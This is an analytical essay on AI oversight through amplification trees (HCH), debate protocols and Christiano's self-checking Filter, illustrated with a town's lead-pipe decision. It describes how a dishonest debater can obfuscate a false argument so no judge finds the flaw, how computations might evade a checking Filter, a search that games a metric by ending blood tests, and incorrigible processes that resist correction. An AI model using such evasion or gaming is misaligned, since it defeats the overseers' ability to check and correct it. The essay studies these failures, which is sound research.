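Sometimes the person at the root could easily check an answer. For example, the figure of minus 400,000 dollars might come with a note giving the assumed price of 20,000 dollars per child, but the person doesn't bother to read the note.

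Checking usually takes questions or time. Without the note, the root would have to use one of its five questions to find out about the price. Going through the whole tree would take 195 hours, or about five working weeks, at fifteen minutes for each of the 780 subcalls.

The person at the root could not check some other answers even if someone showed them all the work. Suppose the harm estimate rests on a statistical model of how lead affects children's development, and this person has never studied statistics. They could read every line of the analysis without learning whether it was any good.

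An answer can also be easy to check in one respect and very hard in another. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

| What the root could do | Example | Claim most at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the answer easily, though it doesn't | The price is in an unread note | Identity |
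| Check it at a cost | The price is three levels down | Direction |
| Not evaluate it, even with the full record | The estimate rests on statistics the root can't follow | Safety |

The unread note is mainly a problem for the claim that the tree's intention is identical to the root's, since the root can't have intended a price it never saw. The root can easily regain direction of the work by reading the note. When checking everything would take too much effort, the root can correct only the part it inspects, and the rest stays as the subcalls left it. When the root can't evaluate the answer at all, the safety claim also loses its support, because even a root with excellent intentions would pass on harmful advice as readily as good advice.

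None of this bears directly on exclusion. Someone who can't confirm by hand that a 600-digit number is prime can use a program to find out, and the program is no more an agent than a calculator is. If the person knows in advance that the program works, it is even a tool in the strict sense. So a root can direct work that it can't check, provided it has good reason beforehand to rely on whatever does the work. Those reasons matter more as checking gets harder.

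### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano to describe a large amplified tree that no one had distilled. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages to one another, none of them with any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's English speaker who produces Chinese replies by following rules. His argument against relying on such a system goes roughly like this:

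1. An agent's alignment applies only to what the agent understands.
2. In a tree that solves problems too hard for any of its members, no member understands which of the tree's actions have which consequences, or why.
3. So no member's good intentions govern what the tree as a whole does.
4. So if the tree is aligned, something other than its members' good intentions must make it so.

The most obvious reason to expect the tree to behave well no longer holds, so someone needs to supply another. This applies to the root too, because it is one of the members and understands the whole no better than the others do. This does not mean that the tree will do harm.

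Yudkowsky's example is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. If good people operate its parts by hand and none of them knows what it is computing, their goodness doesn't make what the machine does good. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they think they should doesn't help, because they can't tell whether the computation serves good or evil. Similarly, the person in Searle's room could produce an order for a Chinese restaurant but couldn't make it reflect their own taste in food.

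Yudkowsky contrasts amplification with AlphaGo. The rules of Go define winning, which gives each round of AlphaGo's training an outside standard, whereas a question-answering tree has only its members' opinions to judge answers by. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

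The first premise is too strong. Parents who give a sick child medicine usually don't understand how the drug works, but their wish for the child to recover still governs what they do, because they took advice from people who understand the drug and want the same thing. Good intentions can govern actions a person doesn't understand if someone else has both the understanding and the intentions, but in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy no one has the understanding.

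The argument then depends on the second premise, and here the Turing machine may be a misleading comparison. In the town's tree, the person at the root understands that a net benefit is a benefit minus a cost. The node below understands that the total harm is the number of children times the harm to each. Someone understands each step, even though no one understands the whole calculation. The operators of the Turing machine don't understand even the individual steps. Amplification therefore depends on whether hard problems divide into parts that mean something to the people working on them. Christiano thought this was his real disagreement with Yudkowsky, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

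His main reply is that he plans to avoid problematic optimisation, both inside the parts and in the way they combine. By this he means any process that searches for or selects a harmful result. A system without such optimisation may make many mistakes, but it won't be working against anyone. To check whether an action has a harmful purpose, he would have a more capable overseer look inside the system that proposed it.

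This reply doesn't depend on the root directing the tree. It would apply equally to a tree whose root understood none of the answer, and it requires as much of a bottom-level subcall as of the person at the root. If Christiano is right, a tree can be safe even when the direction claim is false, but its safety wouldn't come from having a good root.

### Whether the root has to know what it is doing

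Yudkowsky's first premise resembles an older claim about individual actions. Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe it. Someone writing their name knows what they are writing without watching the pen. This knowledge guides the pen, which is why she described such practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands".

If she is right, the delegation view has a problem with every answer that the root can't evaluate. The person at the root doesn't know whether they are advising the council well, so they aren't intentionally advising it well, even if the advice turns out to be good.

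Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe concerns a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, or even believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if all ten copies are legible, the man is certainly making them intentionally. Kirley (2023) reports in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that for many years the consensus was that such cases refute Anscombe. A defender of the delegation view can argue that the root is in the same position as the copier, because it intends to give good advice without knowing whether it is succeeding, and that if it succeeds, it does so intentionally.

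Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, discuss two philosophers who resist Davidson's verdict. Michael Thompson compares making the ten copies to buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares the copier to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Thompson also finds the case peculiar because the man gets only one attempt, whereas a person would normally keep trying until there were ten copies.

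A person at the root who can check the answers, even with a lot of work, can find the bad ones and try again. More attempts don't help when the person can't evaluate an answer, because they can't tell which attempts succeeded.

Shepherd and Carter agree with Davidson that intentional action doesn't require knowledge, but they think a better example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, when the average major-league player hit .263. Because he fails so often, Pujols doesn't usually know in mid-swing that he is getting a hit. But he gets many of his hits intentionally, because they result from his control, a skill built through years of practice that leaves less to luck. On this account, people can act intentionally with a much higher rate of failure than knowledge allows.

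So good advice from the tree may still be the root's intentional doing, despite the root's ignorance. But the root must control the advice, and control is different from reliability. If the tree gives good advice nine times out of ten, a gambler who backs strong favourites could win just as often without influencing the horses. Pujols's hits depend on how he swings, but the price depends on the root only if the root's questions carry the council's values down to the subcall that sets it.

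### Repeating an answer on trust

A root that doesn't control an answer may still have good reason to believe it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers a layman who accepts a claim from an expert who has evidence for it. Hardwig thinks it is rational for the layman to believe the claim because he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it.

But the layman's reasons are not evidence for the claim. The case for the claim gets no stronger when the layman learns that the expert has evidence, or when a third person trusts the layman. A sound chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

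In Hardwig's account of this dependence, the layman hasn't carried out the inquiry himself and may not be competent to. He may be unable to assess the evidence when someone presents it, or even to understand it. Hardwig says he is in this last position with relativity, since he lacks the mathematics to read the books that support his belief in it. The root in Christiano's example of a tree that writes a textbook on relativity would be no better off.

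*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes Hardwig's claim that trust provides no evidence. This dispute may not matter much for the root. Hardwig observes that most of his conclusions follow as long as the layman's reasons depend on the expert's, and the root's reasons depend on what happened further down the tree.

When the person at the root writes "wait", then, they know at best that a process they have reason to trust produced that answer. They may not be able to trace it back to anyone who knows that waiting is right. One subcall has the building costs and another has the number of children, so tracing the answer back leads to several subcalls, each with only part of the case.

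The price raises a further difficulty, because Hardwig discusses only claims for which there is evidence. A specialist can have evidence about what another year of exposure to lead does to a child, but how much a town should pay to prevent that exposure depends partly on what the town cares about. A subcall could be excellent at estimating the harm and still set the price according to odd priorities. To defer to it on the price, the root needs reason to think that their priorities agree.

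### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In a company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. The root's power to discard any reply is formal authority, which the paper's model shows may come with little real authority.

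In the model, a principal and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. The principal may overrule the subordinate, but at first neither knows what any project is worth. Before subtracting the cost of the principal's own effort, her expected benefit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where:

- B is what the principal gains from the project that is best for her.
- E is the probability that she finds out what the projects are worth.
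- e is the probability that the subordinate finds out.
- α is congruence, the fraction of B that she can expect from the project the subordinate prefers.

In the simplest version, α is the chance that the principal and the subordinate prefer the same project. If they don't, the principal gets nothing from the subordinate's favourite. The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers cases where she doesn't know enough but the subordinate does, and she approves whatever he recommends.

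Suppose a root can evaluate 5 percent of what it receives, its subcalls find the information they need 90 percent of the time, and congruence is 0.95. Then the total is

0.05B + (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95)B = 0.05B + 0.812B = 0.862B.

This is a good result, but about 94 percent of it comes through congruence and only 6 percent through the root's own knowledge. The subcalls have real authority in the 85.5 percent of cases where they know what to do and the root doesn't. In another 9.5 percent, neither knows and nothing happens.

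If congruence is only 0.5, the total falls to 0.05B + 0.4275B, or about 0.478B. The root has the same formal authority and equally good intentions, and it approves recommendations just as often. It loses almost half the benefit because the subcalls are less congruent with it.

In the model, the principal knows how congruent her subordinate is and can adjust her checking to match. Each extra percentage point of E adds 0.01 × (1 − eα)B to her expected benefit. This is 0.00145B at high congruence and nearly four times as much, 0.0055B, when congruence is 0.5. A root that wrongly believes its subcalls share its priorities will therefore check too little. For answers that the root can't evaluate at all, E is zero whatever effort it makes, and its entire benefit depends on congruence, at 0.855B when congruence is high and 0.45B when it is low.

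Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate would help the principal learn more if he expected to do better under her informed choice than if he were left to decide. In the simplest version of their model, this requires congruence greater than e. If e is 0.9, a subordinate with a congruence of 0.95 volunteers what he knows, and one with a congruence of 0.5 keeps it to himself. The principal therefore gets the least help with checking when congruence is low, which is when she needs it most. This result assumes that the subordinate has interests of his own and acts on them, so it applies only to subcalls for which the exclusion claim is false.

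The model may understate the root's risk in approving recommendations unread. In the model, an uninformed principal loses nothing by approving a recommendation, because the subordinate's favourite never leaves her worse off than doing nothing, but in a tree it might. If the root loses L when a recommendation doesn't suit it, approving recommendations unread makes sense only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. At a congruence of 0.95, L must be less than 19 times B, and at 0.5 it must be less than B.

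A principal can protect herself somewhat by refusing to approve a project until the subordinate has shown that it isn't one of the harmful ones. This works for what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify once she has it. She can't verify soft information, so she can treat it only as a suggestion. A root could demand to see the building costs and check them against the invoices. It could also demand the statistical model, but if it can't follow the statistics, the model would still be only a suggestion.

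### Flaws that no one can locate

Perhaps the root could have the reasoning broken down until each step is simple enough to judge, instead of evaluating the answer whole. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the hope that any AI answer people rely on will rest on something a human fully understood, so that people don't defer to the model much and use it only as a tool.

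The talk's main proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. The critic objects to one function, then to one step of that function, until they are arguing about which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up without reading the program.

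The root of an ordinary tree has no such critic. It receives one answer and decides whether to accept it, much as in what researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A critic doesn't remove the problem of scale, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in skill, but success rates in all four fell as the system under oversight grew stronger.

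In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes described a more basic obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into steps so that both debaters know one step is wrong but neither can tell which.

Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can divide the range of possible factors into intervals and claim, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, they would have to find a factor, and no one knows an efficient way to do that for numbers of this size.

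The trick also works outside arithmetic. Someone defending a false claim F can pick a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and a critic who can't tell whether A is true can't say which. Repeating this on each claim spreads the single error over four claims, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any one of them has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Honest arguments can be just as long, so a dishonest critic can always say that a sound one must have a flaw somewhere, and the judge hears much the same objection whether the argument is sound or flawed.

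Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also affects amplification. It can arise without deception if the tree splits a question into subquestions that its subcalls can't answer reliably. Each step could then look plausible on its own while the final answer was wrong. If the flaw is in one of the 625 subcalls on the bottom level of the town's tree, a root that inspects ten of them at random has a 1.6 percent chance of finding it. A subcall with a bias towards low budgets could also choose such a split on purpose, and the root couldn't easily tell this from bad luck.

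Brown-Cohen and colleagues stop requiring the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one of five subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, Bob gives each a 20 percent chance of being false. Alice can't reliably pick out an estimate that is far off, so an obfuscated argument gains her very little and is no longer a way to win.

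The price is that some good arguments lose too. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win requires her argument to be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, a breakdown is ρ-stable if giving every subclaim a chance of at most ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error about stability, which they corrected in a 2026 revision.)

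Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies find this. Overturning the claim would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong. Choosing that quarter at random gives each favourable study a 25 percent chance of being wrong and overturns the majority every time, so ρ is 4. An honest Bob can win on average against a false argument that isn't stable. The method therefore errs towards rejecting sound arguments, and its guarantee against false ones holds over many questions rather than for each one.

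Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove that last limitation with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks up her claim and says which parts are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which makes Alice lose, or picks a part at random to examine further. He doesn't need to know which parts are false. He weights the parts so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is ρ. If he picks each part with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

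He catches a false claim over d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 studies at each step, four levels and a ρ of 4, this minimum is 1 in 256, so about 770 debates give at least a 95 percent chance of catching it. Checking every item at the bottom would take about 96 million judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do fundamentally better on the same breakdown.

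These results show what honest players can achieve, but leave open whether training will produce honest players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for a similar reason that research on oversight should put learning at its centre. In both protocols, an opponent and a set of rules protect the judge. The judge's good intentions matter for settling the last small question, but not for finding the flaw.

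The savings also disappear when a conclusion needs all its parts to be right. With five parts at each step, ρ is then 5, and over four levels ρᵈ is 625, the number of subcalls on the bottom level. The town's case for waiting is fragile in this way, since a different price would reverse it. The tree could instead use the same facts to conclude that acting now is worthwhile if the council values the harm to each child at more than 30,000 dollars. That conclusion is more robust because it doesn't depend on any subcall's price, and the council can supply its own.

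## Harmful computations that no one in the tree intends

Even if the council supplies its own price and everyone in the tree is trying to help, the tree can recommend something that none of them wants. Suppose one node writes that the council wants a water plan that spends as little as possible, with each recorded case of lead poisoning counted as a loss of 40,000 dollars. Another node receives these criteria and looks for the plan that scores best on them.

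| Plan | Extra cost | Recorded cases | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the pipes this year | $1,200,000 | 0 | −$1,200,000 |
| Wait a year | $0 | 40 | −$1,600,000 |
| Wait a year and stop testing children's blood | −$50,000 | 0 | +$50,000 |

The third plan scores best because a town that tests no one records no cases, but the lead still harms 40 children. The first node's summary was reasonable, since the council's reports show recorded cases, and the second node answered the question it received. No one was biased towards low budgets. Both nodes also understood their own step, unlike the people in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. This is a harder problem for the safety claim than a biased subcall, because searching the tree for a bad motive would find none.

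### One person with a long calculation

In the 2018 thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano said that someone can be aligned and still train an unaligned AI. Wei Dai asked why he would describe the person and the AI differently, since the person, given many copies or a very long time to think, might do the same harmful thing because of the same misunderstanding. Christiano answered that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". When Wei Dai asked again about a single person, Christiano replied that a long computation he carries out himself "can be unaligned even if I am aligned", for exactly the same reason.

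His reply about one person matters more for the delegation view, because someone working alone has no subcalls. No one else sets a price out of that person's sight, no purpose gets lost between nodes, and the person reads every line. The root is the only agent, as the delegation view holds, but the result can still differ from what the root intended. So the presence of other agents can't fully explain the gap, and a designer can't close it just by turning every subcall into a tool.

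If someone plays White against a chess program but has no computer, they can work out Black's moves by following the program's instructions with pencil and paper, each as simple as "add these two numbers" or "copy the larger one". They may want White to win, follow every instruction faithfully, and still see Black win. It is natural to say the calculation was trying to beat them, although no one else took part in it. This player at least knows what the calculation is for, whereas a clerk who scores water plans against a list may not realise that the search can end in a plan the council would hate.

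The clerk's mistake gets more harmful as the clerk works harder, because each extra plan scored is another chance to find one that exploits whatever the list left out. Errors in addition don't usually get worse in this way. A defender of the delegation view could still say that the clerk has only made a mistake, since calculations don't try to do anything. The defender may be right that the search isn't trying to do anything, and so the tree isn't working against the council. Even then, the root's good intentions haven't made the tree serve the council.

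### Best according to the list, or best to do

The two nodes split the council's question in the way Saunders warned about. One writes a representation of the user's values, and the other looks for the best action according to that representation. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano lists this split as one of two "very salient" ways a group can fail to be corrigible even when every member is corrigible.

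In the thread with Wei Dai, he recommends that the node instead ask, as its second question, what it should do given that this representation is its best guess at the user's values. The two wordings are similar, but they lead to different results when the guess is wrong.

Suppose the node thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the council cares about harm to children whether or not anyone records it. If the council does care, waiting and stopping the tests is worth minus 1.55 million dollars, not plus 50,000. The plan's average value is then minus 110,000 dollars. If the node first spends 1,000 dollars' worth of staff time on asking the council, the average rises to minus 76,000 dollars, because the town will replace the pipes if the council cares. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the council cares is above about 0.3 percent. But a node that looks for the best plan according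 to the list would never ask, because according to the list, there is no doubt about what the council wants, and asking would only cost 1,000 dollars.

Another commenter suggested that the original split goes wrong only when the second step uses a better model of the user than the first. The search could then pursue a mistaken version of the user's values while predicting that the user would object if they found out. Christiano was more pessimistic, and thought that asking what is best according to some values would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and a very mild search. The split is a bad way to decide what to do, though it is fine for predicting which action the user would judge to be best.

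Wei Dai had assumed that any sensible representation of someone's values would include uncertainty about those values. Christiano replied that the node must also take into account that these are supposed to be the *council's* values, which is why the council's answer would be informative. And as it reasons back from the goal to the means, it must watch for steps that take away people's control. If it starts planning to ensure that "this meddlesome human" can't stop it, it should notice that the step is bad. In the town's case, such a step might be not mentioning the end of blood testing in the report.

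Even for a small request like making the user toast, Christiano says that the tree should never ask for the fastest way. It should ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for a fast way along with its pros and cons, which the node should work out while devising the method. He admits that this caution probably requires a larger tree for the same quality of answer.

A person can have good intentions without knowing which wording to use. Wei Dai and another participant had misread Christiano's original example, and Wei Dai guessed that more than 80 percent of readers had too. Christiano said he didn't know exactly what the person should do to be corrigible. If people who work on the problem can't easily recognise the dangerous question, a kind and conscientious person at the root could well ask it.

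Christiano accepts that the human must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimisation cause the trouble and avoid them. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but he mostly hopes for progress on the theory. Everyone who splits up questions needs this skill, and in the town's tree that is 156 people, including the root. If each has an independent 99 percent chance of avoiding a dangerous split, the chance that all of them avoid it is about 21 percent.

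*Humans consulting HCH* describes a related trade-off. The more guarded the human is, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests, but the less it can do. The post leaves open whether a prudent person can get a system that is both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

### Ideas that spread because people pass them on

A tree of well-meaning people can also go wrong because of the ideas they pass to each other, since each person chooses which messages to send on towards the root.

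Suppose people pass on a dull but accurate caveat half the time, and an alarming claim such as "whoever asked this urgently needs to know that the pipes may burst" 90 percent of the time. They sincerely think the alarm is important. At the bottom of the tree, one message in 100 is an alarm. In the town's tree, messages pass through three nodes before reaching the root, and alarms make up about 6 percent of the messages that arrive. After ten nodes, alarms would outnumber caveats by more than three to one. No one chose this result, and it doesn't depend on whether the alarms are true.

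An alarm that comes with good replies to likely objections would survive even better. Christiano thinks that, given enough people and rounds, such patterns could become "powerful incorrigible consequentialists", by which he means processes that pick whatever gets results and resist correction. HCH has no size limit, and in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people this selection could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

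This danger may be less serious than it sounds. Much of the distortion in real organisations comes from employees who want credit or promotion, and copies of one helpful person have little reason to compete, though the calculation above doesn't assume that they do. People in the tree can also test some of its claims. An engineer can inspect the pipes to disprove a false alarm about bursting, but an alarming claim about what the town owes its children would be harder to disprove. Christiano thinks he can probably solve the selection problem by making groups more reliable and harder to attack, in the same way as individuals. He also says the subject currently feels "pretty complicated and confusing" to him.

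### A tree that checks itself

Christiano has proposed using the tree to look for harmful computations in its own work. The proposal has two procedures that call each other, Filter and filtered-HCH:

1. Someone in filtered-HCH works out an answer as usual, but puts any subquestions to filtered-HCH rather than to plain HCH.
2. Before the answer goes out, Filter receives a transcript of the questions, subquestions and answers behind it.
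3. Filter asks filtered-HCH for the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
4. Filter then asks filtered-HCH whether, in light of that argument, it should treat the transcript as problematic.
5. Filter does this three times and goes with the majority.
6. If the majority finds a problem, filtered-HCH returns the symbol ⟂, meaning that it gives no answer. Otherwise it returns the answer.

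The people who wrote the answer relied on their helpers' replies, while the people who check the transcript treat it as suspect. In the town's case, someone could easily point out that ending the blood tests would end the records of the harm but not the harm itself. The next person then only has to judge whether that argument is good. Yes-or-no verdicts also make voting easier, because at least two of any three must agree, whereas three advisers may write three different reports.

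To see how much this might help, let ε be the chance that an ordinary computation goes bad. A check is a bigger job than the answer it examines, so suppose it is k times as large and has a chance of about kε of going bad itself. A harmful answer gets through only if at least two of the three checks go bad. If they fail independently, the chance of that is about k²ε². (There are three possible pairs of checks, so 3k²ε² is more accurate, but the rough figure is enough to show the pattern.) This is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/k². For k = 100, that means below one in 10,000:

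| Failure chance without checks (ε) | Failure chance of one check (kε) | Failure chance with checks (k²ε²) | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Ten times worse |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | No change |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 100 times better |

So the checks help a tree that is already very reliable, but by this estimate they could make an unreliable one worse. Making the checks more thorough can also reduce their benefit, because it raises k. If k were 1,000, a failure chance of one in a million would stay at one in a million.

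The estimate also assumes that failures are independent, but the worst ones may not be. An argument that misleads 90 percent of its readers will mislead at least two of three checkers about 97 percent of the time. And because the checkers are copies of one person, all three may approve the third plan if that person has never wondered whether recorded cases might differ from real ones.

### Knowing whatever the computation knows

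If an idea in the tree has become a computation that is trying to get past the Filter, the Filter needs to know at least as much as that computation does. Christiano tries to define this property in *Towards formalizing universality*. He calls it "ascription universality", and he chose an awkward name on purpose because he regards the definition as preliminary.

Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if we would trust its beliefs over those of any computation it might have to check. We find out what the system believes by asking it. Other computations may not answer honestly, or at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to them. For example, the pencil-and-paper chess calculation never states an opinion, but we can infer from its moves that it "believes" a certain line wins for Black. The person doing the sums may not know this. A universal system would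 have to know it, along with whatever else the calculation's methods imply about the position. No fixed system could do this for every computation, so Christiano lets the system grow with the computation it has to check, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than that computation.

He makes "trust" precise by taking the point of view of a particular person. Let E be that person's expectations, E₁ the system's and E₂ the other computation's. The system dominates the computation, from this person's point of view, if

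E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose X is the number of children that the third plan would harm. If the person learns that the search puts this at zero and the checker puts it at 40, they should expect 40. They should also expect 40 if their own guess was ten, because the definition requires them to give up their own view in favour of the checker's.

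A universal Filter would give the root a reason to accept an answer that the root couldn't evaluate. If something in the tree had worked out how to deceive the Filter, the Filter would know that too. It must also know everything that the person judging it knows, so anyone who knows that lead harms children who haven't had a blood test can expect the Filter to know this, even if the search considered only recorded cases. But the Filter could still miss a danger that no one has discovered. The definition also covers only beliefs, so a checker could know exactly what the council wants and not try to achieve it.

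Christiano doesn't think anyone knows how to build such a system. He considers several practical designs and finds none plausibly universal without some extra mechanism. Even the idealised versions would probably need to restrict what each human may read, so that nothing they read could make them behave badly. The system would then lack some knowledge that an ordinary observer has, so it wouldn't be universal from that observer's point of view. Christiano suggests judging it from a more limited point of view, but admits that this risks assuming, without argument, that the limited point of view is good enough.

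### Who controls the checks

Delegated checking at first seems only to add to what the root hasn't reviewed. The town's tree produces 781 answers, including the root's own. Three checks on each answer, with two questions per check, add 4,686 questions, even before the checkers ask any subquestions. The root reads none of the replies. The checkers also have discretion, because they have to decide what counts as "problematic". One might think that 20,000 dollars is a low but defensible price for the harm to a child and let it pass, in which case the root has reviewed neither the price nor the decision to accept it. Another layer of checks would raise the same issue, so at some point someone has to rely on a check that they haven't checked.

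But people can control an institution through checks that they never perform themselves. Suppose a hospital director requires a second pharmacist to look over every prescription. She isn't a pharmacist, so she couldn't do this herself. The hospital's dispensing is still under her control in an important sense. She made the rule because she cares about avoiding errors, and she can change it or replace the people who apply it. If she had cared more about speed, she would have made a different rule and different prescriptions would have gone out. The regress isn't a serious problem for her, because she doesn't need to inspect every inspection as long as she has good reason to think the arrangement works.

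The person at the root could have this kind of control by setting the standard for the checks. They might instruct the Filter to reject any plan that would leave the council knowing less about its children's health. Every checker would get the instruction in the same words, so it wouldn't depend on each node restating the root's purpose in its own questions. Checks could therefore restore some of the root's direction that is lost as questions pass down the tree. This seems to be the best way for a defender of the delegation view to use checks.

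This direction is limited, though. The director's rule prevents the wrong drug from going out, but doctors still choose the treatment. Similarly, the root's instruction would rule out ending the blood tests, but it wouldn't settle whether to replace the pipes this year or next, or what price to use.

In Christiano's proposal, Filter is part of the system's design, and the person at the root doesn't set its standard. Whoever designed the system or supervised its training is in the director's position. They probably also decide whether Filter deserves trust, and others may disagree. Christiano says that a debate he judges might be universal from his point of view, but one Alice judges can't be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree. If the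 person at the root can't tell whether Filter works, they are relying on the engineers' judgment that it does, much as a nurse on the ward relies on the director's rule.

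## What built systems show about direction from the top

No one has built HCH, or a checker with all the knowledge in the rest of the tree. But people have built smaller trees out of models, and their designs and records give some idea of how much direction comes from the top. The useful details for each tree are what the root specified, what was decided in the subcalls, and what the root read before it answered.

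### Relays and book summaries

One of the simplest schemes in Ought's taxonomy is a relay. Workers take turns at one question, and each gets the question, the number of turns left and whatever the previous worker wrote down. Everyone reads the original question, so no one has to restate its purpose. The relay does lose the earlier workers' thinking, apart from their notes. It is also hard to say which worker is the root, because they all receive the question and the one who writes the answer has done only the last fifteen minutes of work.

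In 2021 researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, used a tree to summarise books, a much messier problem than the toy ones of 2018. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. A program cuts a book into chunks, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each chunk. The same model then summarises the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time at the first level, until only one summary is left.

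This tree runs from the bottom up. The researchers' program divides the work, and the root runs last, when it receives the results from below. So none of the work below the root happens because the root asked a question, although the argument from origination assumed that it does.

Every node has the same task of writing the best summary it can at a given length. The purpose reaches the bottom of the tree intact, but it doesn't determine what matters in the story. A node summarising chapter three receives summaries of the earlier text and nothing from later on, so it can't take into account that a gun on the mantelpiece goes off in chapter twenty. If it leaves out the gun, the nodes above can't put it back. Each step shrinks the text by a factor of five to ten. If the factor is ten and there are two levels of summaries below the root, the root receives about 1,000 words summarising a 100,000-word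 book.

One version of the model summarised Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best-rated of its nine attempts mentions a woman called Laura with aggressive breast cancer, but not Michelle Obama or the 2008 election. Laura presumably appears in the book to illustrate a point about health care, but the summary omits that point. Wu and colleagues note that someone with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact like this back to the original text. An omission is harder to trace because nothing in the summary points to it.

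The training did little to correct such choices. People judged each summary only against the text that the node had received, and no reward passed from one node to another, so a root that faithfully summarised misleading summaries could score well. To test the whole system, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the final summaries. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. But whole-book scores were significantly lower than scores for any of the separate tasks, because errors from every level added up. Changing where the program cut the text also changed the summaries significantly, so some of what reached the reader was due to chance rather than any node's judgment.

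### A root that may not read its own answer

In more recent systems, the root decides how to divide the work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a way for a model to handle prompts far longer than it can read. The prompt is stored in a programming environment, and the root model receives only its length, a short opening extract and instructions for accessing the rest. The root writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to other models. It receives only the beginning of anything the code prints. The run stops when the code sets a variable called "Final", whose contents become the answer.

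The subcalls can fill this variable piece by piece until it holds more text than the root could read, and some tasks require this. The argument from the last word assumed that the root writes whatever leaves the tree, but here the root writes the code that assembles the answer. It can print parts of the answer and check them, but the design doesn't require it to.

In one way, this root directs its subcalls better than the person at the top of HCH could. A loop can send the same instruction to thousands of subcalls, so the root's purpose can't get lost through several rounds of rewording. But the subcalls still have to apply the instruction. Suppose 5,000 residents write to the town about its pipes, and the root's code uses subcalls to classify each letter by whether the writer wants the council to act this year. If 2,575 do and 2,425 don't, misreading 3 percent of the first group is enough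 to reverse the majority. The count becomes 2,498 for acting this year and 2,502 against, and the root might see only those two totals.

Judgments like these are a large part of what the subcalls contribute. The questions in one of the tests, OOLONG, depend on labelling nearly every entry in a long list by its meaning. Zhang and colleagues saw the model Qwen3-Coder pass the entries to subcalls line by line. Without subcalls, it had to fall back on searching for keywords. The questions in a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, depend on nearly every pair of entries.

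The researchers also varied the depth of the tree. At depth 0 the root can write code but has no subcalls, at depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths its subcalls can make their own subcalls. The scores below are out of 100. GPT-5 used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, for its subcalls.

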